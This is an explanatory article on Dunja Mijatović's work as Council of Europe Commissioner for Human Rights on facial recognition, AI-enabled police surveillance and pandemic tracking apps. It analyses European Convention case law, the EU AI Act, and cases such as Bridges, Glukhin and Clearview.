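# Dunja Mijatović on facial recognition, spyware and AI-enabled surveillance

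## The Commissioner's office and the legal test for surveillance

Dunja Mijatović is a Bosnian expert on media law who was the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights from April 2018 to March 2024. The Council of Europe is a Strasbourg-based organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. All its members have joined the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that the European Court of Human Rights applies in cases against them. The Commissioner holds an independent, non-judicial office and can advise and criticise member states but cannot bind them.

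During Mijatović's six years in office, European police forces took up facial recognition, governments tried to track the spread of COVID-19 through people's phones, and journalists revealed that Pegasus, a commercial spyware product, had infected the phones of human rights defenders and reporters. In each case she asked for legal limits, sometimes strict regulation and sometimes a moratorium, which is a suspension until states meet stated conditions.

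From 2010 to 2017, Mijatović was Representative on Freedom of the Media at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), with a political mandate to protect free expression in 57 states, according to RightsCon's *Dunja Mijatović*, a conference biography. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly elected her Commissioner in January 2018, and she started on 1 April. Her six-year, non-renewable term ended on 31 March 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Irishman Michael O'Flaherty to be Council of Europe's new Commissioner*. O'Flaherty, an Irish human rights lawyer and former director of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, took over the next day (Council of Europe, 2024).

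In a farewell statement (Council of Europe, 2024), Mijatović named artificial intelligence among the subjects that needed continued work, but did not mention surveillance. She does not appear to have spoken publicly about surveillance since. She reappeared in the Bosnian press in November 2026, in Slobodna Bosna's *31 godinu nakon Dejtona, stiže brutalna dijagnoza* (2026), for a podcast on Bosnia's political stagnation.

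### What a Commissioner can and cannot do

The member states' governments created the office in 1999. Their founding resolution requires the Commissioner to respect the competence of the Convention's supervisory bodies and rules out individual complaints. Someone who believes the police have tapped their phone unlawfully therefore cannot get a ruling from the Commissioner, but can still tell the Commissioner about it. According to the Council of Europe, the Commissioner may draw conclusions and take wider initiatives based on reliable information about what has happened to individuals.

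The Commissioner visits countries, writes to ministers, issues Recommendations to all member states and publishes short essays under the heading "Human Rights Comment". Mijatović's last visit, three days in Montenegro, covered social cohesion, hate speech and freedom of expression, according to the Council of Europe's *1st Quarterly Activity Report 2024* (2024). Since 2010, the Commissioner has also had the right to submit written comments to the Strasbourg court and take part in its hearings.

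Governments do not have to follow a Commissioner's recommendations, but a judgment of the Court binds the state that lost the case. To carry more weight than other critics, a Commissioner therefore has to show that existing law already requires what she is asking for. For surveillance, that law begins with Article 8 of the Convention.

### The Convention test

Article 8 protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. The right is not absolute. A public authority may interfere with it, provided that the interference passes each part of a test:

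1. *It is in accordance with the law.* Some rule of national law must permit the measure, people must be able to find that rule, and it must be clear enough to show when and on what conditions the authorities may act. A suspect need not be able to predict the day on which the police will start listening. But the law has to set limits on official discretion.
2. *It pursues a legitimate aim.* Article 8 contains a closed list, which includes national security, public safety, the prevention of crime and the protection of health.
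3. *It is necessary in a democratic society.* The Court takes this to mean a pressing social need, and a measure proportionate to it. Usefulness to the police is not enough.

Suppose detectives suspect a warehouse owner of burning down his own buildings for the insurance money, and want to listen to his calls for a month. The tap is plainly an interference with his Article 8 rights. A published statute allows judges to authorise taps in arson cases for up to thirty days, and regulates who may hear the recordings and when the police must destroy them, so the tap has a proper legal basis. If the detectives had relied on an internal police circular instead, the tap would have violated Article 8 even if the man was guilty. The aim, preventing crime, is legitimate, as it usually is in such cases. Most of the argument is about necessity, which depends on whether there is real evidence against this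 man, whether the detectives could have got what they need from his bank records, and what happens to his calls to his daughter or his lawyer. If the detectives had no suspect and asked to tap every phone in the street, the statute might conceivably allow it and the aim would be the same, but it is hard to see how the measure could be proportionate.

People cannot complain about surveillance they do not know about. The Court faced this problem in *Klass v. Germany* (1978). It accepted that people could challenge a law on secret surveillance without proving that anyone had used it against them, and it looked for safeguards in independent control of the surveillance. A judge or another independent body can decide beforehand whether to authorise the measure (prior oversight), and someone outside the service can review what it did afterwards (subsequent oversight). In *Malone v. United Kingdom*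 (1984), a case about a police phone tap, the Court found a violation at the legality stage because English law left it unclear how far the executive's discretion went. It therefore did not need to decide whether the tap had been necessary.

Some of the three conditions are harder to apply than others. Anyone can read a statute and judge whether it is clear, but necessity depends on how well a measure works and what else was available, and a security service usually holds that information and prefers not to share it. The Court also leaves governments some latitude in judging what their situation requires. Because the test applies to particular measures and the laws behind them, a Commissioner who asks for a halt to a whole technology needs a further argument, for instance that no existing law contains adequate safeguards, or that the intrusion is so deep that hardly any use could be proportionate.

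Article 10 of the Convention protects freedom of expression and Article 11 freedom of assembly and association, and both allow restrictions on much the same terms. They become relevant when surveillance touches on what people say or whom they meet. If the warehouse owner's phone belonged to a reporter, the tap might expose her sources, and the Court requires an especially strong public interest before a state may do that. If it belonged to the organiser of a demonstration, people who had planned to march might stay at home. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech, protest or contacts because somebody may be watching. This matters for proportionality because the harm extends to people whom the police never monitored.

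The Council of Europe also has a 1981 treaty on personal data, which was modernised in 2018 as Convention 108+. Under the modernised treaty, organisations may process personal data only on a lawful basis and in proportion to a legitimate purpose. National law must provide additional safeguards for biometric data, which are body measurements that can identify a person, such as a face image converted into numbers. People also have a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing without having their views taken into account. States can make exceptions for policing and national security, but, as under Article 8, each exception must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.

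### From the law to rules for AI

In July 2018, three months into the job, Mijatović published a Human Rights Comment on safeguarding human rights in the era of AI, and described balancing technical development with rights as urgent. The following February, in *Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights calls for human rights*, Mijatović (2019) warned that "unfettered technological development" could uproot protections that Europe had taken seventy years to build. She named privacy, equality, expression and assembly as rights at risk, and argued that the existing human rights framework must apply.

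Mijatović set out what this would mean for a ministry or a police force in the Council of Europe's *Unboxing artificial intelligence* (2019), a Recommendation to all member states dated 14 May 2019. It has ten steps and covers AI in general, from welfare to policing, with facial recognition as one case among many.

The central demand is a human rights impact assessment, a published review of how an AI system may affect people's rights. A public authority should carry one out before it buys or develops the system, and repeat it while the system is in use. This means the authority considers necessity, as the Convention test requires, while it can still decide against the purchase. If the assessment shows a real risk to human rights, the authority has to set out measures to prevent or reduce it. If the system is already running, the authority should suspend it immediately until those measures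 are in place. If the authority cannot meaningfully reduce the risk, it should not use the system.

That last rule is strict, but its effect depends largely on who applies it. An authority that wants a system, and may already have announced it, is not the best judge of whether the risk is "real". Mijatović therefore added outside review to the authority's own assessment, and asked for independent oversight bodies that could investigate on their own initiative and handle complaints. She also told authorities not to buy from suppliers who insist on confidentiality that would prevent a proper assessment.

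Under the Recommendation, states should provide a remedy even to people who only suspect that an opaque AI system, working without their knowledge, contributed to a measure against them. If people first had to prove that an algorithm had flagged them, hardly anyone could complain. The same problem arose in *Klass*.

The steps depend on governments being willing to restrain themselves, and half a year later Mijatović was blunter about why they might not be. In a speech in Vienna on 8 November 2019, published by the Council of Europe as *Governing the digital world to protect democracy and security*, she called the "cozy relations between technology companies and state security agencies" alarming and tied their growth to the fight against terrorism. She argued that states had enlarged their "surveillance arsenal", which had not always improved safety, and had on several occasions used it to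 silence criticism, restrict assembly or control minorities. She named no company or state, so the speech expresses concern more than it provides evidence.

Mijatović accused governments of misusing surveillance, but she also called on them to "retake control" of the digital world, arguing that voluntary standards would not stop bad business practice. These positions are in tension unless someone independent also oversees governments, and she did ask for stronger independent oversight in the same speech.

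### What the 2023 follow-up found

Four years after the Recommendation, Mijatović reviewed how far states had followed it, partly through an exchange of views with 30 heads and senior representatives of national human rights bodies. In the resulting *Human rights by design* (Council of Europe, 2023), she concluded that states had acted on some points, but not consistently. A Council of Europe summary lists three types of obstacle: piecemeal approaches that cover only some sectors and rights, too little transparency, and governments that react to private developers when they could be steering AI towards the protection of rights.

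Most schemes for assessing AI were voluntary exercises for companies, and many referred to ethics rather than the legal obligations Mijatović wanted. In 2022, the Netherlands became the first member state to require human rights impact assessments from public institutions that use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. No state appeared to have consulted the public about buying or using a specific AI system. Trade secrets still kept information from courts and regulators.

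She also had doubts about leaving oversight to data protection authorities, as many governments had done. These bodies can impose fines, but they seldom have the mandate or expertise to protect other rights, and data protection law does not fit a system that does harm without processing personal data. The second objection is weaker for surveillance than for AI in general, since surveillance nearly always involves collecting personal data. But a privacy regulator may still pay little attention to how cameras affect a demonstration.

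Some courts had meanwhile applied the Convention on their own. In the Council of Europe follow-up, Mijatović cites a 2020 ruling in which the District Court of The Hague overturned a law that let the Dutch government use a risk model to identify people suspected of welfare fraud. The court found that the law violated the right to privacy. Such cases were few and took years to reach even a first decision. She read their small number as a sign that much harm goes unreported, which is plausible, though the number alone cannot show how much harm there is. She also complained that states were generally moving too slowly, citing the continued use of highly intrusive spyware as an example.

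Her recommendations repeat many of those from 2019, including mandatory assessments before and after deployment and better access to information for regulators. The most important one for surveillance is that courts, regulators and national human rights bodies should have the power to stop further harm, including by imposing moratoriums on use, deleting datasets and destroying systems that are "the product of unlawful data processing". In 2019 the duty to suspend a risky system was to fall on the authority running it, and oversight bodies were to have a more general power to intervene. The new recommendations specify what outside bodies should be able to order. Deletion and destruction matter because an agency that switches off an unlawful system but keeps the data and the software built from them can switch it on again later.

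In 2023 Mijatović complained that rules centred on human rights were still missing in many areas. The EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty on AI were then under negotiation and have since been adopted. O'Flaherty regards the framework they provide as "robust". After an expert consultation in May 2025, reported in the Council of Europe's *The human line*, he said the immediate challenge was to put it into effect.

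## Facial recognition in policing and at protests

Facial recognition software converts a picture of a face into a string of numbers, called a template. Two pictures of the same person produce similar templates. The police keep the templates of people they are looking for on a watchlist, and the software scores how closely each new face resembles each entry. If a score passes a threshold the police have chosen, an officer gets an alert and decides whether to act on it. With a lower threshold, the police miss fewer people on the list but stop more innocent people.

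In live use, cameras compare everyone who walks past with the watchlist within seconds, which means taking a template from every passer-by before the police know whether any of them matters. In retrospective use, the police start with an image they already have, say a still of a burglar from a shop's security camera, and try to identify that one person by searching a database such as their own custody photographs. The difference can shrink in practice, since nothing technical stops a police force from running footage of a whole demonstration through the software a week later.

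In the 2019 Recommendation, Mijatović asked states to regulate facial recognition strictly, through legislation that clearly limits its use, and to be open with the public about it so that people could still exercise their freedom of assembly. This implies that some uses are acceptable, but she did not say which.

She was more alarmed four weeks later at RightsCon, a digital rights conference in Tunis. In *Speech by Commissioner Dunja Mijatović, at the world’s leading summit*, Mijatović (2019) cited a New York Times article from Kashgar, a city in western China, on how the authorities used facial recognition to keep tight control of the Muslim community. She told the audience that anyone who thought this did not concern them because it was far away was "terribly wrong", and gave a warning about the growth of state surveillance that she would repeat in Vienna five months later. Kashgar is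 good evidence of what the technology can do for a government that no court restrains, but it is not evidence about European police, and she offered none. She wanted human rights standards in the design and use of technology, and more money and training for human rights defenders, but did not ask for a ban.

Mijatović does not appear to have called for a general ban or moratorium on facial recognition during her term. She came closest in 2023, when she advised Serbia not to introduce it in public spaces.

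### The letter to the French Senate

In November 2020 the French National Assembly passed a "global security" bill that would have let the police film crowds from drones and make wider use of body cameras. Mijatović wrote to the Senate's law committee on 15 December, before it took up the bill, and the Council of Europe (2020) published the letter in French.

The bill listed many grounds for flying drones, including the security of public gatherings. Mijatović objected that the list was too vague and that poor privacy protection could keep people away from demonstrations. She asked the senators to define the grounds more strictly, improve how police inform the people they film, and bring the recording and storage of images into line with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. She did not ask them to remove the drone provisions, but she urged them to delete Article 24, which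 set a penalty of a year in prison for publishing a police officer's face with the manifest aim of harming the officer.

French police could already use body cameras to prevent incidents, gather evidence and train officers. The bill added a further purpose, informing the public about the circumstances of police operations. Mijatović had read the Assembly's debates, where supporters of the clause said officers needed to answer misleading videos on social media. She concluded that the real purpose was to let the police reply to their critics "before the court of public opinion", and that this was not a legitimate aim for filming people under Article 8. This is legally the most unusual point in the letter, because governments seldom lose at the legitimate-aim stage of the Convention test.

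The letter mentions facial recognition once, citing guidelines on peaceful assembly from the OSCE's human rights office and the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. Under the guidelines, police should use recorded images to identify people, including with facial recognition software, only where someone has committed a criminal offence or there is reasonable suspicion of imminent criminal behaviour. Three days later, the Council of Europe press release *The French Senate should amend the General Security Bill* quoted Mijatović stating the same limit. She had evidently adopted it, but it comes from non-binding guidelines, and neither the letter nor the press release bases it on a judgment of the Strasbourg court.

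Parliament kept the drone provision, but in May 2021 the Constitutional Council, which can review French laws before they take effect, struck it down. The Council reasoned that drones can film many people without anyone noticing and follow them over a wide area, and that Parliament had not fairly balanced their use against privacy. It also struck down the rewritten Article 24. Mijatović's letter may have helped, but the French ombudsman, several UN rapporteurs and many campaign groups had raised concerns before her.

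A second law, of January 2022, allowed police drones again under tighter conditions. Police may use them at gatherings only if there is a risk of serious disorder. The law forbids facial recognition on the drones, and the Constitutional Council added that police may not run the footage through facial recognition software elsewhere. For drones, this is stricter than the limit Mijatović had asked for, which would have allowed identification after a crime. The ban does not stop French police from comparing a suspect's picture with photographs in the national criminal records file, which they have been able to do since 2012.

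### Can live cameras meet her limit?

The limit in the letter works well for retrospective use. If a shop camera films someone at a march throwing a petrol bomb, the police may try to identify the thrower because a crime has been committed, but they may not identify the people standing behind merely because they were there.

The wording does not settle whether the police may use live cameras. It refers to recorded images, so its drafters may not have been thinking of live ones. One could argue that the police identify only the person who sets off an alert, since the system deletes everybody else's template, a string of numbers, a moment later. A camera that looks for people wanted for crimes would then be allowed. One could also argue that taking a template from a face already counts as using an image for identification. The police would then need grounds to suspect each person who walks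 by, which they cannot have.

Other passages that Mijatović took from the same guidelines help, at least with protests. Under them, the police should use intrusive surveillance at an assembly only if there is clear evidence that people are planning imminent unlawful acts, such as violence or the use of firearms. Checking every marcher's face against a list is surely intrusive, so live facial recognition at an ordinary peaceful march would fail this condition whatever "identification" means. The guidelines on assembly do not apply on a shopping street, so the difficulty remains there. EU data protection law raises a similar difficulty, because it requires authorities to collect no more personal data than they need. *Navigating data governance risks* (2024), an article on police facial recognition under EU law, lists this principle of data minimisation among those that the technology puts at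 risk.

By 2023 Mijatović had moved towards the stricter reading. Serbia was preparing a law on internal affairs that would have allowed the police to capture and analyse biometric data in public spaces and identify people remotely. Mijatović (2023), in *Report following her visit to Serbia from 13 to 17 March 2023*, recounted the objections of Serbian and international experts that nobody had shown the system was necessary, that indiscriminate surveillance fails the proportionality test, and that the police would process personal data en masse before identifying anyone in particular. She called on the authorities not to introduce biometric surveillance of public spaces and to amend the bill accordingly.

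Mijatović is asking one country not to start, in a report that also describes heavy policing of demonstrations there. During environmental protests in 2021, Serbia's interior minister had called protesters "foreign agents" and opened a hotline for reporting people who blocked roads. A government with that record is hard to trust with cameras that can identify everyone in a crowd, and the experts had also pointed to a lack of accountability for earlier abuses. So the advice may owe as much to Serbia as to the technology. The report also says that any such technology the authorities "may still decide to put in place" must comply fully with the Convention and the data protection treaty. This fallback would make little sense if Mijatović thought no such system could ever comply, unless she included it to keep some influence over a government likely to ignore her. The press release, the Council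 of Europe's *Serbia*, leaves out the fallback and so sounds closer to a ban than the report does.

### Regulation, moratorium or ban

Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had gone further than Mijatović six months before the letter to the French Senate. The South Asia Times' *Facial Recognition Software Comes Under UN Scrutiny* reported that in June 2020 her office called for a moratorium on facial recognition at peaceful protests until states met conditions that included transparency, oversight and human rights due diligence. These conditions are close to what Mijatović wanted from regulation, but a call for regulation leaves the police free to keep using the technology while parliament debates, which can take years.

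In 2021 Bachelet's office extended its call for a moratorium to all remote biometrics in public spaces, according to Biometric Update's *UN rights report calls for moratorium on remote biometrics in public*. Her successor, Volker Türk, said in November 2023 that scanning crowds or protests was indiscriminate and carried an "unacceptable risk to human rights", Biometric Update reported.

The committee for Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, took a position between Mijatović's and Bachelet's. Its guidelines of January 2021 ask for a specific legal basis and strict necessity. They would let police use live facial recognition covertly only against imminent and substantial risks to public security that the police have documented in advance. For live use in places people can freely enter, the committee wanted a democratic debate and "the possibility of a moratorium"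 pending fuller analysis. Mijatović could have cited this in Serbia and asked for a moratorium across the continent, but she did not.

Data protection officials as well as campaigners called for an outright ban. In June 2021 Andrea Jelinek and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who led the EU's two data protection bodies, called a general ban on facial recognition in publicly accessible areas "the necessary starting point", according to Fortune (2021). Human Rights Watch (2023) argued that the technology has "no safe use-case" on the streets or at borders, because governments already use it against protesters and ethnic minorities and self-regulation by the companies that sell it does not work. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification*, a guide from a network of European digital rights groups, adds that people cannot freely consent to the cameras if they can refuse only by staying out of the street.

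The consent argument is stronger against a supermarket than against the police, who do not normally need consent to investigate crime. Anyone arguing for a ban on police use has to argue either that no safeguard can make scanning a whole street proportionate, or that the police will not keep to the safeguards. Mijatović accepts much of the evidence for both claims but does not conclude that police use should be banned across Europe.

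Police argue that the cameras find people who would otherwise stay free. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the British government credits the technology with helping to catch "thousands of dangerous criminals every year". London's Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces with live cameras in the year to September 2025, made 962 arrests and counted ten false alerts. Eight of the ten concerned Black people, which is a bad sign, though ten cases are too few to prove much. The low error rate is a serious answer to the complaint that the technology does not work, but it does not address the objection to scanning roughly 3,300 faces for each arrest. The figures also do not show how many of the 962 arrests the police would have made without the cameras.

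### The Bridges judgment and the Clearview fine

In her 2023 follow-up, Mijatović cited two British facial recognition cases, among others, to argue that people need remedies for harm done by AI systems and that existing legislation did not adequately provide them. The first was brought by Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner whom South Wales Police had probably scanned twice in Cardiff, once on a shopping street and once at a protest outside an arms fair. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. The follow-up records the court's findings that the force's data protection and equality assessments were inadequate and that the legal basis left too much discretion to police officers. That discretion covered whom to put on the watchlist and where to set up the cameras.

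The follow-up does not mention that Bridges lost on proportionality. The court held that the effect on him was negligible because the system deleted his template almost at once, and that the scanning of thousands of other people did not give that effect more weight. If that is right, the central objection to live cameras fails, and the Convention requires only a clear law with decent assessments. But a chilling effect harms a crowd, and a court may miss it by examining one person's privacy at a time.

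The force rewrote its policies and returned to using the cameras. Parliament did not pass a law on the subject, and other police forces in the country adopted live facial recognition under general powers and guidance. The Home Office did not announce specific legislation and an independent watchdog until November 2026. The government plans to legislate through a Police Reform Bill for England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The article also reports that the official who oversees biometrics and surveillance cameras supports the plan but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards. Campaigners still call live use indiscriminate, and the policing minister has replied that the police must use it proportionately, as TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports.

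The other case concerns Clearview AI, an American company that copied pictures of faces from websites and social media into a database its customers could search. In May 2022 the UK data protection regulator fined it £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. Mijatović listed the fine among the remedies that regulators had begun to provide. Five months after her follow-up was published, a tribunal overturned the fine, ruling that Clearview's services to foreign law enforcement fell outside UK data protection law.

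An appeal tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and gave Clearview permission to appeal in December, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The tribunal decided only that the regulator had jurisdiction, not whether the fine should stand, according to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026). The case reached the Court of Appeal in the week of 19 October 2026 (Crane, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal*, 2026). Clearview argued that its technology does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that the deletion order could end its business (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Mijatović complained in the follow-up that remedies take years, and the fine has become an example of that delay.

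### Glukhin v. Russia and the EU's AI Act

Two months after the follow-up, the Strasbourg court gave its first judgment on facial recognition. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an activist who faced prison for protesting. The police found pictures of him online, worked out who he was and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration. Glukhin said that the police had used facial recognition both to identify him and to find him through the metro's live cameras. He could not prove it, because Russian law did not require the police to record such use, but the Strasbourg court accepted his account because the government offered no other explanation of how the police had found him so quickly.

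In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) the Court found violations of privacy and of free expression. It doubted that Russian law was clear enough, but based its decision on necessity. Glukhin had been peaceful and his offence was minor, and the Court held that live facial recognition in particular requires the highest level of justification. The limit in Mijatović's letter depends on whether there has been a criminal offence, but not on how serious it was, so a state that makes minor breaches of protest rules criminal could satisfy it. Under *Glukhin* such a state would still have to justify using the technology for a minor offence. The Court did not rule out facial recognition against serious crime. Russia had already left the Council of Europe, so the judgment matters mainly as a precedent for the states that remain.

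The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats most facial recognition as either a prohibited practice or high-risk AI, as Zulehner (2024) explains in a thesis on the Act. Since February 2025, it has prohibited police from using live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, except to search for specific missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to act against an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in listed crimes, such as murder and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

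A member state that wants to use the exceptions must pass a national law. The police need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority beforehand, or within 24 hours in an emergency, and must assess the effect on fundamental rights. Even with these safeguards, the cameras will scan everyone in the area, which the Act allows for grave crimes but campaigners oppose in all cases. The Act also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, as Clearview did.

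The Act's rule on retrospective facial recognition comes close to the limit in Mijatović's letter. Police may not use the technology in an untargeted way, without a link to a crime, a genuine threat of one, criminal proceedings or a missing person, and in most cases they need authorisation within 48 hours. But this rule is in the part of the Act on high-risk systems, and an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for systems of this kind to December 2027, as the National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". Until then, national law, data protection rules and the Convention govern police use of the software on footage of demonstrations.

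## Pandemic tracking and quarantine surveillance in 2020

When COVID-19 reached Europe in early 2020, governments ordered people to stay at home and looked for ways to check that they did. Mijatović responded on 29 April 2020 in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Wyborcza, in an article that the Council of Europe (2020) also published. She accepted that a death toll of more than 200,000 explained extraordinary measures such as lockdowns, and she thought digital tools "worth exploring". But she wrote that the health emergency must not become "a carte blanche to snoop on people's lives", and that the restrictions must not outlast it.

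Mijatović's seven examples included Russia's use of facial recognition cameras to enforce quarantine orders, without adequate guarantees that the authorities would not use them for other purposes. Azerbaijan required citizens to report their movements by text message to an electronic system, which could let the police monitor them. Montenegro's government published a web page listing the names and addresses of people it had ordered to self-isolate for 14 days after returning from abroad. The list, which any neighbour could read, was meant to deter them from going out.

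In Poland, people in quarantine had to use a government app and send time-stamped selfies with GPS coordinates, or risk a police visit and a heavy fine. Turkey announced a similar compulsory app to follow people who had tested positive. Madrid's regional government at first planned to share its app users' personal data with firms that helped develop the app, including Google and Telefónica. In the United Kingdom, the Guardian found that technology firms were processing confidential patient data without transparency or accountability.

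Montenegro and Poland are the stronger cases because both had already intruded on people's privacy. For Azerbaijan, Mijatović pointed to what the police might be able to do, and Madrid had corrected its app by the time she wrote.

### Three demands

Mijatović argued that the Strasbourg court allows states to use personal data in an emergency, but only under precise conditions, with legal safeguards and independent supervision. She added two requirements to the usual Convention test, that a measure be the least intrusive possible and that it end when the reason for it does. She did not cite a particular judgment.

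Mijatović first demanded that digital tools be anonymous, encrypted, decentralised, open source and available to as many people as possible. Their use had to be voluntary, transparent, limited in time and restricted to health protection, and users had to be able to opt out at any time and delete all their data. Second, laws that let states collect personal data had to comply with the privacy case-law of national and European courts. Third, she wanted independent scrutiny by judges, parliaments and national human rights bodies. At a minimum, data protection authorities had to test and approve each tool before the state used it.

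Mijatović's design conditions suit an app that warns people about infection, but not one that enforces quarantine, which was the purpose of several of the measures she had criticised. No app can check anonymously whether a particular person is at home, and someone who means to go out is unlikely to volunteer to use it. A state that met all her conditions therefore could not enforce quarantine by phone, though she did not say that states must never do so.

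A day earlier, Alessandra Pierucci, chair of the Council of Europe's committee for the data protection treaty Convention 108, and Jean-Philippe Walter, the organisation's Data Protection Commissioner, had expressed more basic doubts about contact-tracing apps. They noted that there was no evidence that the apps worked and asked, "are the promises worth the predictable societal and legal risks?", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Council of Europe experts release joint statement on digital contact tracing*. If governments used the apps anyway, they wanted use to be voluntary and for a limited period, without location data, according to the Council of Europe.

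Their conditions largely match Mijatović's, but their question of whether a measure works comes first in law, because an ineffective measure cannot be necessary. Mijatović warned against believing that technology could "solve it all" and repeated that measures must be necessary, but she did not demand evidence that they work.

### How a decentralised app works

A contact-tracing app alerts users if they were near someone who later tested positive. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020) describes a design that does this without revealing to the authorities who met whom.

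1. Each phone broadcasts a random-looking identifier by Bluetooth and changes it frequently.
2. Each phone records the identifiers it receives from phones nearby. So far, all the data stay on the phones.
3. Three days later Marta tests positive. If she agrees, her phone uploads the identifiers it has broadcast to a central server. It does not upload the ones it has received, so the server has no record that she met Piotr.
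4. Piotr's phone regularly downloads the identifiers of infected users and compares them with those in its own memory.
5. The phone finds a match, estimates the risk from how close the two phones were and for how long, and warns Piotr. The health authority learns about him only if he gets in touch.

In a centralised app, Marta's phone would upload the identifiers it had received, and the server would match them to permanent pseudonyms and alert her contacts. Anyone who controlled the server and could link the pseudonyms to names could work out who had met whom.

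Poland had a decentralised tracing app, ProteGo Safe, as well as the quarantine app that Mijatović criticised, Kwarantanna domowa ("home quarantine"). *COVID-19 Technology in the EU* (Aszodi, Galaski and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, describes both in enough detail to compare them with her list.

| Mijatović's condition | ProteGo Safe | Kwarantanna domowa |
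|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Random keys | Name, phone number, address, photos and location |
| Decentralised | Contact records on the phone | Central government servers |
| Open source | Yes | No |
| Voluntary | Yes | Compulsory from 1 April 2020, with fines of up to 5,000 zloty (about €1,100) |
| Restricted to health protection | Warnings and health advice | Police access to the data |
| Limited in time | 14 days of storage | Six years of storage, except for selfies |

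The quarantine app also used facial recognition to verify users' identity from selfies, which they had to send within 20 minutes of receiving a text message. It is doubtful that all this was necessary. People could avoid the app by saying they had no suitable phone, and some who sent selfies every day told reporters that the police still visited daily.

Poland's data protection authority did little to provide the independent scrutiny that Mijatović wanted. It raised problems with ProteGo Safe before launch, including the lack of an impact assessment. But when the country's ombudsman asked it to examine the quarantine app, it replied that it saw no need for further action. The ministry said it had assessed the app's impact, but had not published the assessment by March 2021.

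Most European governments ended up with decentralised apps, but Mijatović had little to do with it. On 10 April 2020, before her article appeared, Google and Apple announced a shared system for tracing apps that kept contact data on the phone. Apps that did not use it worked badly on iPhones unless their developers found a workaround, and most governments gave in. Of the 55 countries in Convention 108, 26 chose a decentralised app and 14 a centralised one, according to GDPR Report's summary of an October 2020 Council of Europe review. Aszodi and colleagues welcomed the privacy protection but objected that companies without democratic accountability had overruled elected governments. Mijatović should have been uneasy too, since five months earlier she had called on governments to "retake control" of the digital world.

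### Did voluntary, anonymous apps work?

A voluntary app that gives the authorities almost no information may do little against an epidemic. In four weeks of autumn 2020, Poland recorded 166,000 new diagnoses, but only 241 of those diagnosed entered their result in the ProteGo Safe app, according to a blogger cited by Aszodi and colleagues. Jan Kleijssen, a Council of Europe director, told a European Parliament hearing in June 2020 that less than 6% of Austrians had downloaded their country's app, as Gessant reported in *Mr Kleijssen has doubts about tracing apps to control Covid-19*. He also doubted that voluntary downloading was an entirely free choice, since people could face pressure or discrimination.

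White and van Basshuysen (2021), in *Privacy versus Public Health*, put part of the blame on decentralisation. Users had to wait for a positive test before the app warned their contacts, and by then the contacts might have infected others. Warnings could go out sooner if users could report symptoms, but many reports would be mistaken. A central server can follow a user's contacts over time. If none of them falls ill, the report was probably a false alarm, and the server can release them from quarantine. A decentralised system cannot do this because no single part of it holds all the data.

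White and van Basshuysen also deny that decentralised apps are private by design. Someone who records a neighbour's identifiers can later check whether those identifiers appear among those of infected users. After a burglary, the police could search suspects' phones for an identifier that a Bluetooth sensor had picked up at the scene. White and van Basshuysen conclude that a centralised app may carry less ethical risk overall, once one counts the infections it could prevent.

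That conclusion depends on who runs the server. It may well hold for a government that people have good reason to trust, but Mijatović was writing for 47 member states, which then included Russia and Azerbaijan. A design that does not depend on governments acting in good faith makes more sense for such a group.

England and Wales provide the best evidence that a decentralised app can work. Their NHS COVID-19 app used the Google and Apple system, as ProteGo Safe did, so the design alone cannot explain Poland's failure. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) reports about 13.5 million active users at the end of 2020, or 29% of people over 16. It estimates that the app's contact tracing averted about 1 million cases (range 450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000) in its first year. Oxford researchers had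 argued in April 2020 that an app could suppress the epidemic if about 60% of the population used it. No European app had reached that level by February 2021, but the British figures suggest that an app can be useful well below it.

Kendall and colleagues calculated the estimate by multiplying the number of warnings by factors including the share of warned users who were infected and how far they cut down on risky contacts. The researchers had little data on the cut in contacts and assumed it was 60%, later 40%. Their team also included staff of the agency responsible for the app. Still, the warnings clearly reached people at higher risk, since recently warned users always had at least twice the odds of reporting a positive test as other users. An accidental experiment also supports the estimate. When a software update in October 2020 nearly tripled the number of warnings per case, the estimated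 benefit rose by a similar factor.

Kendall and colleagues note that the app's anonymous, minimal data limited their analysis. This is awkward for Mijatović, because the anonymity she asked for makes it harder to show that an app is necessary.

Evidence from elsewhere is thinner. For the Western Pacific, Bannister-Tyrrell, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness of digital contact tracing*, found only two studies that measured effectiveness, and these showed little or none. Another review, *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions*, found that apps combined with manual tracing work well if many people use them, but warned that high uptake "is not a given".

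Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic reported on testing and tracing in November 2026. It found that digitally excluded groups had difficulty accessing the apps, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*. Mijatović had asked for tools that as many people as possible could use, but not everyone had a smartphone.

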